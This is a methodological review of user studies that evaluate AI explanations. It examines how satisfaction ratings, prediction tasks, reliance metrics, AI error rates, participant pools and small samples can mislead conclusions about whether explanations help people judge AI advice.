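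Shymanski and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in satisfaction between empty and informative explanations, and conclude that both satisfy people equally. But a difference may still exist, especially since each group had only about 30 people. The same reasoning would imply that having no explanation is as satisfying as having one, since that difference wasn't significant either. This contradicts the abstract's claim that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of quality. Average satisfaction was even somewhat higher in the group without explanations. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that people may have found the explanations annoying because the rest of the screen blurred whenever the agent gave one.

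The test scores should also be treated with caution. The researchers excluded 163 of the 371 puzzle attempts because people gave up, spent more than five minutes, or made more than ten mistakes. People's ratings of their own chess skill had no detectable link to their scores, so some participants may not have been trying very hard.

In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same researchers ran a better version with 189 people, who chose the age at which an American should start claiming a Social Security pension. People who wait get larger monthly payments but have fewer years to collect them. After each practice case, participants saw the best age. An informative explanation might add that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments, while an empty one might say only that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits.

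In a test without explanations, people who had seen informative ones were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those who had seen empty ones and 2.87 for those who had seen none. The difference between informative and empty explanations was significant. This time the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which can support a claim that two groups are about the same. It showed that people were about equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were informative or empty, but it did not show equivalence for satisfaction with the practice section or ratings of the explanations' power. Empty explanations again did no better than no explanation on satisfaction, though only the question about the practice section could be put to all three groups.

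Some ratings did correlate with performance. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section (a correlation of −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and rated the explanations as more powerful (−0.32). But they gave these ratings after a test that showed them their errors and earnings, so they may have been rating their own success. If so, the ratings would be much less informative in real use, where people often never learn how well they did.

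Empty or poor explanations don't always increase trust. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and found that bogus explanations made fewer of them follow the AI. People have a reason to doubt an explanation that looks wrong, but nothing to object to in one like "This move is the most advantageous".

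### Six ways to show a model's reasoning

The experiment by Lim and colleagues is a useful test of ratings because it compared six formats for a language model's reasoning instead of two. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, and the researchers kept only the problems it answered correctly in all six formats. They then planted one error in some of the reasoning traces. Fifty people, recruited through university classes, looked for errors, rated how easy the reasoning was to understand, and chose a favourite format.

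| Format | Chose it as favourite | Reported an error in a correct trace | Found the planted error | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Most common answer from five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
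| Filled-in template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

Participants' favourite format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors, and plain step-by-step reasoning was the best. But the plan won by only 13 votes to 11, so two people changing their minds could have reversed the result. Plain reasoning also got the highest ratings for ease of understanding and for how far people would rely on it, so a designer who used either rating would have chosen the best format. The ratings people gave while looking at the reasoning were more useful than the vote for a favourite at the end of the session.

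Participants were also partly right about the format that split a problem into smaller ones. More of them chose it than any other as the best for locating errors, and they found 90.5% of the planted errors with it. But they seem to have missed how often it led them to see errors that weren't there. Each person saw each format only once in this part of the study, so only a few people account for the gap between the highest and lowest false-alarm rates.

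### When the explanation gives away the answer

Prediction tasks have a different weakness: people may be able to read the answer off the explanation. Suppose a participant has to predict the bank's decision on the woman who wants £20,000, and sees her feature scores. The scores add up to 65 towards rejection and 10 towards approval, so the participant predicts rejection. This only required adding up the scores, so it doesn't show that the participant could predict the decision on anyone else.

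In a prediction task, an invented explanation would score as well as an accurate one if it led participants to the right output. A method could even get a perfect score by stating the output directly, as in "The system will reject this application."

Studies still show participants explanations of the same model output they have to guess. *InterroLang* (2023), which tested a system that explains a language model through conversation, did this with six participants, four of whom had co-written the paper.

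Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out to build a fairer test. They made four changes to the usual design:

- They explained some cases and tested people on others, so that the explanations couldn't give away the answers.
- They measured how well people predicted the model after seeing the same examples without explanations.
- They included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows nothing about it can score 90% by giving the true answer.
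- They made people predict every case. Otherwise a method that explains only a few easy cases could look better than it is.

The study also included a counterfactual version, in which people saw a case, the model's output and an explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version of the case. Here the explanation is for the case shown, but it can't by itself reveal the answer, because the alteration changes the output half the time.

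Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics made more than 2,100 predictions about two models. One judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other judged whether people earned more than $50,000. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME, which scores features, and a "prototype" method, which shows a similar case. They found only two clear improvements:

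- LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from about 71%.
- Prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, from about 63%.

Even the gains from LIME and prototypes are uncertain. The true effect of LIME could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points, and that of prototypes from 1 to 18. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so they could expect about one to look significant by chance. No group took the test twice without explanations, so some of any improvement may have come from practice. The other methods may help too, since a study this small could easily miss a gain of five points.

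A prediction task can show what an explanation leaves out. In one example, a model classified a review calling a film "bittersweet" as positive, and one method explained this with a rule: if the review contains "bittersweet", the output is almost certainly positive. People then had to predict the output for an altered review, which replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help them predict the new output, which was negative. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right.

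Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy between a fall of 2.9 points and a rise of 5.2. That range allows for a modest link, and Hase and Bansal note that they haven't shown there is none. LIME had the highest average rating for both models and was also the method that most clearly helped with the income data.

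Earlier prediction studies had mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one in which people could predict a model's output from certain explanations alone, and another in which highlighting parts of an image didn't help people predict how a model would answer questions about it. The results may differ partly because some explanations revealed more about the model's output than others.

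### Faults nobody thinks to look for

Even a fair prediction task covers only the cases that the researcher includes. Suppose a model for reading X-rays has learned to rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. Researchers call such a tag a spurious cue, because it is correlated with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. The model behaves normally on X-rays without a tag, so if the task includes only those, a participant could learn to predict its output perfectly without discovering the fault.

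In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on spurious cues. They added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category, then checked that adding the same cue to a new image usually changed the model's output to that category.

They asked 200 people to examine models that identified dog breeds and to rate how likely they would be to recommend each one for use. This was not a prediction task. It measured a judgement that matters more in practice, which is whether a model is fit to use. The researchers told only some participants that the model might rely on spurious cues. These were the median ratings, where 1 meant "definitely not" and 5 meant "definitely":

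| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only people who saw scores for named concepts clearly rejected it with one. These scores measure how much a concept, such as floppy ears, affects the model's output. They can also measure the effect of a tag, but only if someone thinks to include tags as a concept.

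Adebayo and colleagues call the explanations ineffective when the cue is unknown, but the explanations seem to have raised some doubt, though not enough for people to reject the faulty model. People who saw heatmaps or concept scores without a warning rated that model one point lower than the sound one. The participants also had less expertise than the paper's references to practitioners suggest, since 52 of the 200 had no familiarity with machine learning.

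In separate measurements without participants, the researchers found that heatmaps often highlighted a tag even when the model didn't rely on it, so a user who knows about tags could reject a sound model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic view of finding unknown cues and proposes a way to measure how well different explanation methods reveal them.

These results also suggest a problem with tests in which the researcher tells people what to look for. Such tests can show that an explanation helps people confirm a suspicion, but users of a real system often don't suspect anything.

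### When a shortcut is good enough

The usual defence of both shortcuts is that realistic studies cost too much. Buçinca and colleagues accept that requiring one for every new idea could slow the field down, and they call for cheap tests that predict what will happen in real use. The argument is strong when the intended users are doctors or loan officers, whose time is expensive, but weaker for studies of the general public. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, the proxy task took 7 minutes on average and the real task took 10.

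Sometimes a rating measures the actual goal. People may stop using a tool they dislike even if it would help them, so companies have good reason to ask whether users are satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues give the example of a patient who wants to know that a prescription treats their condition but has no interest in the chemistry. Reassurance may be all this patient wants, though it should be true. Eiband and colleagues suggest that an app could show new users a placebic explanation until it has enough information for a real one, but they also worry that companies could use placebic explanations to deceive people.

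Some users do need to predict what a system will do. Someone deciding whether to apply for a loan wants to know if the bank will approve it, and a person supervising a self-driving car needs to know what it is about to do. For them, a prediction task measures performance on the real task, as long as the explanation doesn't give away the answer.

Prediction tasks can also help researchers find out why an explanation failed. If loan officers make poor decisions with an explanation, they may have misunderstood or ignored it. Officers who can predict the system's output on new cases have probably understood the explanation, so a clearer one is unlikely to help them.

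It is riskier to use ratings or prediction tasks to decide which designs deserve a full study. A researcher who had only the prediction scores for the plates of food would have had no reason to choose examples over ingredient lists.

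## How the choice of measure and the AI's accuracy change a study's verdict

Researchers can have people make the real decision, rather than use ratings or prediction tasks, and still reach the wrong conclusion. They have to choose what to compare the explanation with and how to count people's answers, and they usually also decide how often the AI will be wrong. The same explanation can look helpful under one set of choices and harmful under another.

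### Four things to compare

Suppose the bank tests its system on old applications, for which it knows the right decision, and gets these invented results:

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 70% |
| AI alone | 85% |
| Officers with the AI's advice | 80% |
| Officers with the advice and an explanation | 82% |

The explanation added two percentage points. If the bank had left out the officers who got advice without an explanation, it would have compared 82% with 70% and might have credited the explanation with all 12 points. If it had left out the officers who worked alone, it couldn't have told whether the system helped. Without the AI's own score, it wouldn't have noticed that following every recommendation would have scored higher than all three groups of officers.

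The AI's own accuracy can be measured without participants, but it can change how a study's result looks. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices in used-car adverts were reasonable. Every participant got advice from GPT-5.1, which had seen the photographs and the technical details. Some also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the details alone, some saw written explanations, and some saw both the separate conclusions and the explanations.

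People who saw only the advice made the right decision 61.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for people who saw everything. The AI was correct on 75% of the cars, so both groups would have done better by always following its advice. Nobody worked without advice, so we can't tell whether the AI improved or worsened people's decisions.

The AI's score can also show that an experiment had little chance of success. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Guo and colleagues calculated how well an ideal decision-maker could do by choosing, for each review, between the person's own answer and the AI's. The AI was so much better than the people that even this ideal decision-maker would have gained little over copying it, so no explanation could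 have made people and the AI together much better than the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the AI's accuracy to people's.

### One pattern of behaviour, three verdicts

Suppose that explanations make people accept right answers 85% of the time instead of 70%, and wrong answers 65% of the time instead of 50%. To find out whether people now make more correct judgements, we also need to know how often the AI is right:

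correct judgements = (share of answers that are right × share of right answers accepted) + (share that are wrong × share of wrong answers rejected)

If the AI is right 90% of the time, this gives:

- without explanations: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%
- with explanations: 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%

The same sum for less accurate systems gives very different results:

| How often the AI is right | Correct judgements without explanations | Correct judgements with explanations |
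|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 56% | 50% |

People behave identically in all three rows. They accept the AI's answers more readily, whether right or wrong, which helps when most of the answers are right. Average agreement with the AI rises by 15 points in every row, so a researcher who measured only agreement would see the same effect whether the explanations helped or harmed.

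The used-car experiment shows the same pattern. People who saw everything accepted more of the AI's right answers than people who saw only the advice (77.4% against 67.8%), but also more of its wrong ones (64.6% against 56.2%). If both groups had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, those who saw everything would have made the correct decision about 73% of the time, against 65% for those who saw only the advice. With an AI that was right 30% of the time, they would have done worse than the advice-only group, at 48% against 51%.

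### Better judgement or readier acceptance

An explanation can make people better at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, more willing to accept any answer, or both. A simple measure of how well people tell them apart is the share of right answers they accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. Someone who accepts every answer scores zero, as does, on average, someone who tosses a coin.

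In the invented example, this gap is 20 points with or without explanations, so the explanations led people to accept more of the AI's advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In the used-car experiment, it was 11.6 points for people who saw only the advice and 12.8 for people who saw everything.

Mishra and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations increased "appropriate reliance", because they use the term to mean the share of correct decisions. They warn that the increase is not evidence that people got better at spotting wrong advice. Other researchers use the term only when people beat both their own unaided score and the AI's. No group in the experiment met that standard, since all of them scored below the AI's 75%.

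The experiment was also a hard test of whether separate assessments help people find errors, because Mishra and colleagues picked the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its two assessments agreed or conflicted. People followed the advice more often when they saw the two agree, even though the advice was no more likely to be right. With an ordinary system, agreement may well be a sign that the advice is right, so relying on it could help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

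The average rate at which people agree with an AI doesn't show whether they can tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of an AI that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions and a person who follows it on seven, an agreement rate of 70%. All ten decisions are correct if the person follows the seven right recommendations and rejects the three wrong ones, but only four are correct if the person follows the three wrong ones and four of the right ones.

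A trust rating is even less informative, because it is a single number for the whole system. It could rise because people learned when the AI is right or because they stopped checking its answers.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured in some way whether people relied on AI at the right times. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 measured overreliance, and eight reported average agreement. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or how often people changed their answers, so the field as a whole probably depends more on these measures than the 22 experiments do.

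Schoeffer and colleagues also show that people have few chances to correct an accurate AI. If the AI gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, a person who overrides it 21 times will fix at most ten mistakes and create at least 11. Anyone who overrides such a system more than a fifth of the time will therefore do worse than the AI alone, however good their judgement.

Guo and colleagues applied a similar distinction to the law school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. They calculated how much accuracy people lost by accepting the AI's answers too often overall, and how much by accepting them on the wrong questions. People did accept slightly too many answers, but this reduced their accuracy very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer where their own was better. So a general warning to trust the AI less would hardly have helped, but an explanation that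 showed where the AI tends to fail might have.

The size of that loss is less certain, because the ideal decision-maker in the main analysis effectively knows in hindsight which answer was right, and no real person could match that. Guo and colleagues report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious benchmark.

### Would they have made the mistake anyway?

By the usual definition, a loan officer over-relies on the AI if he agrees with its wrong recommendation to reject a good applicant, even if he had already decided to reject her.

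Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that leave such cases out. People first answer alone, then see the advice and answer again. The researchers count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's right answer, out of all the times they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
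- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own right answer, out of all the times they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes that nobody can infer reliance in the excluded cases, where the person and the AI already agree. That is true of the final answer, but the AI's agreement could still make the officer more certain of his mistake and less likely to look again, and neither measure would detect this.

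Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half saw the AI's advice alone, and half also saw highlighted words that had influenced it.

| | Advice only | Advice and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept their own right answer | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

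The explanations made people more willing to accept correct advice, and the trust ratings give no hint of it.

People who saw only the advice switched from a right answer to a wrong one 28.1% of the time, and from a wrong answer to a right one 29.6% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% of cases in which people kept a right answer as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But the two switching rates are similar, so people seem to have been reluctant to switch whatever the advice. With highlighted words, the rates were 30.5% and 38.9%, which hints at better judgement, though the difference could still be chance.

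The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples switched to correct advice more often than people whose explanations only scored features. But they were less likely to keep their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. The size of both effects is very uncertain. Averaging the two measures could have hidden that the examples helped with one kind of mistake and made another worse.

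Asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's advice can skew a study's results. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did this, but many real users see the advice from the start. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may also cling to their first answer. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing inside the model no longer did harm when people made their own estimates first. Researchers who always ask for a first answer may therefore miss some of the overreliance in ordinary use.

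### Five ways to present an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people on answers that most couldn't check. The questions were maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem.

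Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and said whether each was right. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest were a random selection. On top of $3 for taking part, people earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different things:

- the answer only;
- the answer with DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace;
- the answer with a short summary of the trace;
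- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was right, whether or not it was;
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which the other model argued both for and against it.

| What people saw | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong | Right answers accepted (approx.) | Wrong answers accepted (approx.) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
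| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60% | 54% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75% | 54% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66% | 51% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

The share of accepted answers that were wrong is easy to confuse with the share of wrong answers that people accepted. To get from one to the other, take a group of 25 people, who between them judged 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones:

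- With the answer only, they accepted 57.3% of the 200 answers, or about 115. Of those, 47.3% were wrong, which is about 54.
- With a one-sided explanation, they accepted 66.0%, or 132. Of those, 43.9% were wrong, which is about 58.

Of the 100 wrong answers, people accepted about 54% without an explanation and 58% with a one-sided one. (These rates are approximate because the paper's tables differ by a point or so.) But one-sided explanations also led people to accept about 14 more right answers, so errors made up a smaller share of what people accepted. A designer who wants to know how many errors users will accept needs the share of wrong answers accepted. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer that a user has already accepted needs the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

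Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it, but they report no significance tests, and by their definition every kind of explanation reduced it. They acknowledge in a footnote that false trust was highest in the group with no explanation.

The abstract also claims that these explanations made people accept answers whether or not they were right. The traces don't fit that claim, because people who saw them accepted about 15 more right answers in every 100 and hardly any more wrong ones. One-sided explanations fit it a little better, but a four-point rise could easily be chance in groups this small.

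Traces and summaries also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although Palod and colleagues claim that only the two-sided explanation did. People who saw traces made just as many correct judgements as those who saw the two-sided explanation. With summaries, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone, though the changes were smaller.

People still accepted the fewest wrong answers with two-sided explanations and the most with one-sided ones, and the 11-point gap is a good reason to run a larger experiment. Average agreement can miss differences in which answers people accept. The two-sided group and the group with no explanation both accepted 57.3% of answers, but more of the answers the two-sided group accepted were right.

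The model produced arguments against right answers as well as wrong ones, so it isn't obvious why these arguments would help. For a correct answer to a calculus problem, it listed mistakes that somebody might have made, such as leaving out a factor of one half, but found no actual mistake. Readers may have judged how convincing each side was, or may have read more carefully.

Two-sided explanations didn't work best for everyone, though the subgroups compared are small. They led to the highest share of correct judgements (64.0%) among people who thought they could solve a problem given more time. But people who said they already knew the answer did best with no explanation (80.0%) and worst with a two-sided one (61.5%), and those who couldn't solve the problem did slightly better with traces.

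Participants found the one-sided explanations most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the traces), although a different model had written those explanations afterwards. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right in 55.8% of their judgements, compared with 66.7% when they didn't find it helpful. They gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

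The best choice of explanation also depends on the AI's accuracy. In Palod and colleagues' study, where the AI was right 50% of the time, two-sided explanations led to slightly more correct judgements than one-sided ones. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in that study, about 71% of their judgements would be correct with one-sided explanations and 66% with two-sided ones. One-sided explanations would lead to more correct judgements once the AI's accuracy exceeded roughly 64%. Above that, two-sided explanations are preferable only where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it often does in medicine.

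### How often should the AI be wrong?

DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025. Leading models now make far fewer mistakes on exam problems like these, so an experiment where the AI is wrong half the time may seem out of date.

The main reason to test with a less accurate AI anyway is that researchers can't study how people respond to errors without showing them some. If the AI were right 99% of the time, 25 people judging eight answers each would see about two errors in total. Palod and colleagues add that with a nearly perfect AI, people who accept everything are almost always right, so every kind of explanation appears to work well.

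A high error rate can also be realistic, because even a very accurate system does badly on some questions, and a company may ask people to check only those. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers made them much more accurate on the questions it had got right, but gave no meaningful gain on the ones it had got wrong.

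An experiment with many AI errors may give misleading results, because people may behave differently when errors are common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people searching for targets missed a larger share of them when they were rare. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. If AI errors work the same way, people in an experiment with many errors will look more vigilant than they would be in real use. This is only an analogy, because the people in those studies were not checking an AI's advice.

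*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that people respond to the errors they see. Its 577 participants saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

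The bids fell by only six cents. A 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents, and a 50% chance is worth 25, so the bids should have fallen by 20 cents if people expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration. Bidding for a tool is also different from deciding whether to accept a particular answer.

Error rates probably matter less when people don't find out which answers were wrong. In the hotel review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was right 86% of the time but chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. They gave participants no accuracy figure and no feedback during the main task, so people could suspect a high error rate only if they noticed the errors themselves.

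A high AI error rate is reasonable for measuring how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, but it is a poor basis for claims about overall accuracy in real use. Researchers can report the two acceptance rates separately and use them to calculate overall accuracy at the real system's error rate. They can also show a second group fewer errors to check whether the acceptance rates stay the same.

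As an AI gets more accurate, people's overall accuracy becomes a worse guide to whether they catch its mistakes. In the invented example, if the AI were right 99% of the time, explanations would raise correct judgements from about 70% to 85%, but the share of the AI's errors that people caught would fall from 50% to 35%. A bank that employs loan officers mainly to catch those errors would be worse off, even though its officers made more correct decisions.

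## Participants, incentives and statistics

Feature scores may not improve the decisions of the bank's loan officers, even if they helped people in a study that measured everything the bank cares about at the bank's own error rate. The participants may have been students who had never assessed a loan and lost nothing by being wrong, and there may have been too few of them to tell a real improvement from luck.

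### Crowd workers, students and professionals

Researchers can recruit hundreds of crowd workers in a day, but few of them know the job being studied, and those paid per session earn more per hour by hurrying. Students are easier to supervise, though they tend to resemble one another and may know more about AI than ordinary users. Professionals know the job but are scarce. Rong and colleagues cite one study with 14 medical professionals and another with five radiologists, while some studies of lay people had more than 1,000 participants.

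Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, audited 220 papers with user studies. In 152 of them, the intended users were all lay people, and 70% of those papers did not report asking participants about their technical background. That background can matter. In a study by Ehsan and colleagues, students of AI trusted unlabelled numbers more than other participants did.

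Peters and Carman also found that 68% of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. They counted a paper if it had even one such sentence in the present tense, such as "People prefer item-centric" explanations. Some of the researchers were probably just following the usual style of writing.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online workers. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by crediting effort instead of talent. They did 20 tasks with each of five interfaces. Four of the interfaces included a verdict from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and the researchers chose the tasks so that it was right 80% of the time. These are the results for three interfaces:

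| | Tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Correct with the verdict and written reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong, verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong, with written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Wrong when the AI was right, verdict only | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Wrong when the AI was right, with written reasons | 15.6% | 11.5% |

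Across both groups, written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, but didn't significantly change their accuracy. Highlighted words had no clear effect on reliance. People took longer with both kinds of explanation, about 10 to 13 seconds per task instead of 6 or 7.

The tutors were less willing than the online workers to follow the AI, which Chen and colleagues attribute to expertise. But the tutors were no better at the task on their own, perhaps because everyone had just completed the same training module. They were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. Written reasons increased errors on the AI's wrong verdicts by nine points among tutors and four among online workers, but the paper reports no test of whether that difference is more than chance. So the experiment is decent evidence that these two groups treat AI advice differently,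 but weak evidence that explanations affect experts and novices differently.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays. All received written advice, and on half of the X-rays, arrows marked the area that supported it. The arrows raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists and by a non-significant 3.4 points among the radiologists.

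The radiologists' and non-radiologists' gains from the arrows differ by just over two points, and the margin of error on that difference is about seven points, by a rough calculation from the reported statistics. The results therefore don't establish that arrows help only the non-radiologists. The radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were already right about 90% of the time.

The advice in this study was always correct, so a doctor who agreed with it counted as accurate. The arrows may have helped doctors see the problem, or may only have made them more willing to agree. Gaube and colleagues say they wanted to test an ideal case, and warn that the benefit depends on the AI being highly accurate.

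Crowd workers are sometimes a reasonable substitute for domain experts. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, gave heatmaps to factory workers checking circuit boards for defects, then repeated the experiment with crowd workers. The heatmaps improved accuracy by 7.7 points for the factory workers and 6.3 for the crowd workers. Some of the defects were missing components, which a person can often see once a heatmap highlights the right spot. Interpreting feature scores for a loan decision takes more background knowledge, so crowd workers may be a poorer substitute for loan officers.

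### What a mistake costs

Study participants usually lose a few pence for a wrong decision, whereas a loan officer's mistake can cost the bank thousands of pounds. Participants with more at stake might check the AI more carefully, so experiments may exaggerate overreliance.

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, an experiment first posted in 2025, found signs of the opposite. Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in cartoon creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 images alone, then judged the same images with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them. One group learned that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The other learned that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, which would shrink below 90% and disappear at 75%. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

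The group with higher stakes took longer over each decision with the AI, but they were no more accurate and over-relied on it more. Over-relying was a poor strategy, because anyone who always copied the AI would have been right 70% of the time and lost the whole £4.50. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may defer to the AI because they doubt their own judgement.

Only 52 people took part, and the difference in overreliance barely reached significance. Both groups gave the task's importance a median rating of 5 out of 5, so the higher stakes may not have felt much higher. The AI gave no explanations, so the experiment can't show whether stakes change how people use them. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that real users will be more careful than participants.

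Participants also need to know which mistakes matter most. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that results are hard to interpret when researchers don't give participants a well-defined decision problem. For example, if researchers don't say how much worse it is to approve a bad loan than to turn away a good customer, a participant who rejects every doubtful application may be making mistakes or being cautious.

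### Short sessions and simulated systems

Most participants use a system once, for less than an hour. Gaube and colleagues told doctors to expect their study to take 10 to 15 minutes. A loan officer who uses a system for a year may learn where it fails, or may stop reading its explanations.

Researchers often make sure that the AI's first answers are correct. Chen and colleagues did this for the first five tasks with each interface, so that early errors wouldn't put people off, and Johnson did it for the first six images. A deployed system, however, can make mistakes from the first day. Early experience seems to matter. In an earlier study by Gaube's team that included some wrong advice, doctors rated the AI's correct advice 4.96 out of 7, compared with 5.28 in a later study that used the same X-rays but only correct advice.

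Some experiments have no working AI. Buçinca and colleagues simulated theirs, which let them choose which plates of food it would get wrong. This is a sensible way to study how people react to a particular mistake, but a real system's mistakes may be harder to spot than invented ones, or may cluster in cases the researcher didn't think of.

Explanations written by researchers are a bigger problem. In Gaube's experiment, a senior radiologist placed the arrows and other radiologists checked them. Participants therefore saw what a careful expert would point to, whereas a real method might highlight a hospital's tag or the edge of a rib. Senoner and colleagues argue that such annotations can't show whether real explanations improve performance. Researchers can still use them to test whether a good explanation would help before spending years building a method to produce one.

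### How much 25 people can show

Suppose an experiment has 25 people in each group and each person judges four wrong answers, as in Palod and colleagues' study. Each group makes 100 judgements. If people accept about half of the wrong answers, the standard error of a group's acceptance rate, which is its typical distance from the true rate, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

Both groups have this uncertainty, so the standard error of the difference between them is:

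√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, or about 14 points. If one group accepts 58% of wrong answers and another accepts 47%, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 25 points in the same direction to 3 points in the opposite direction.

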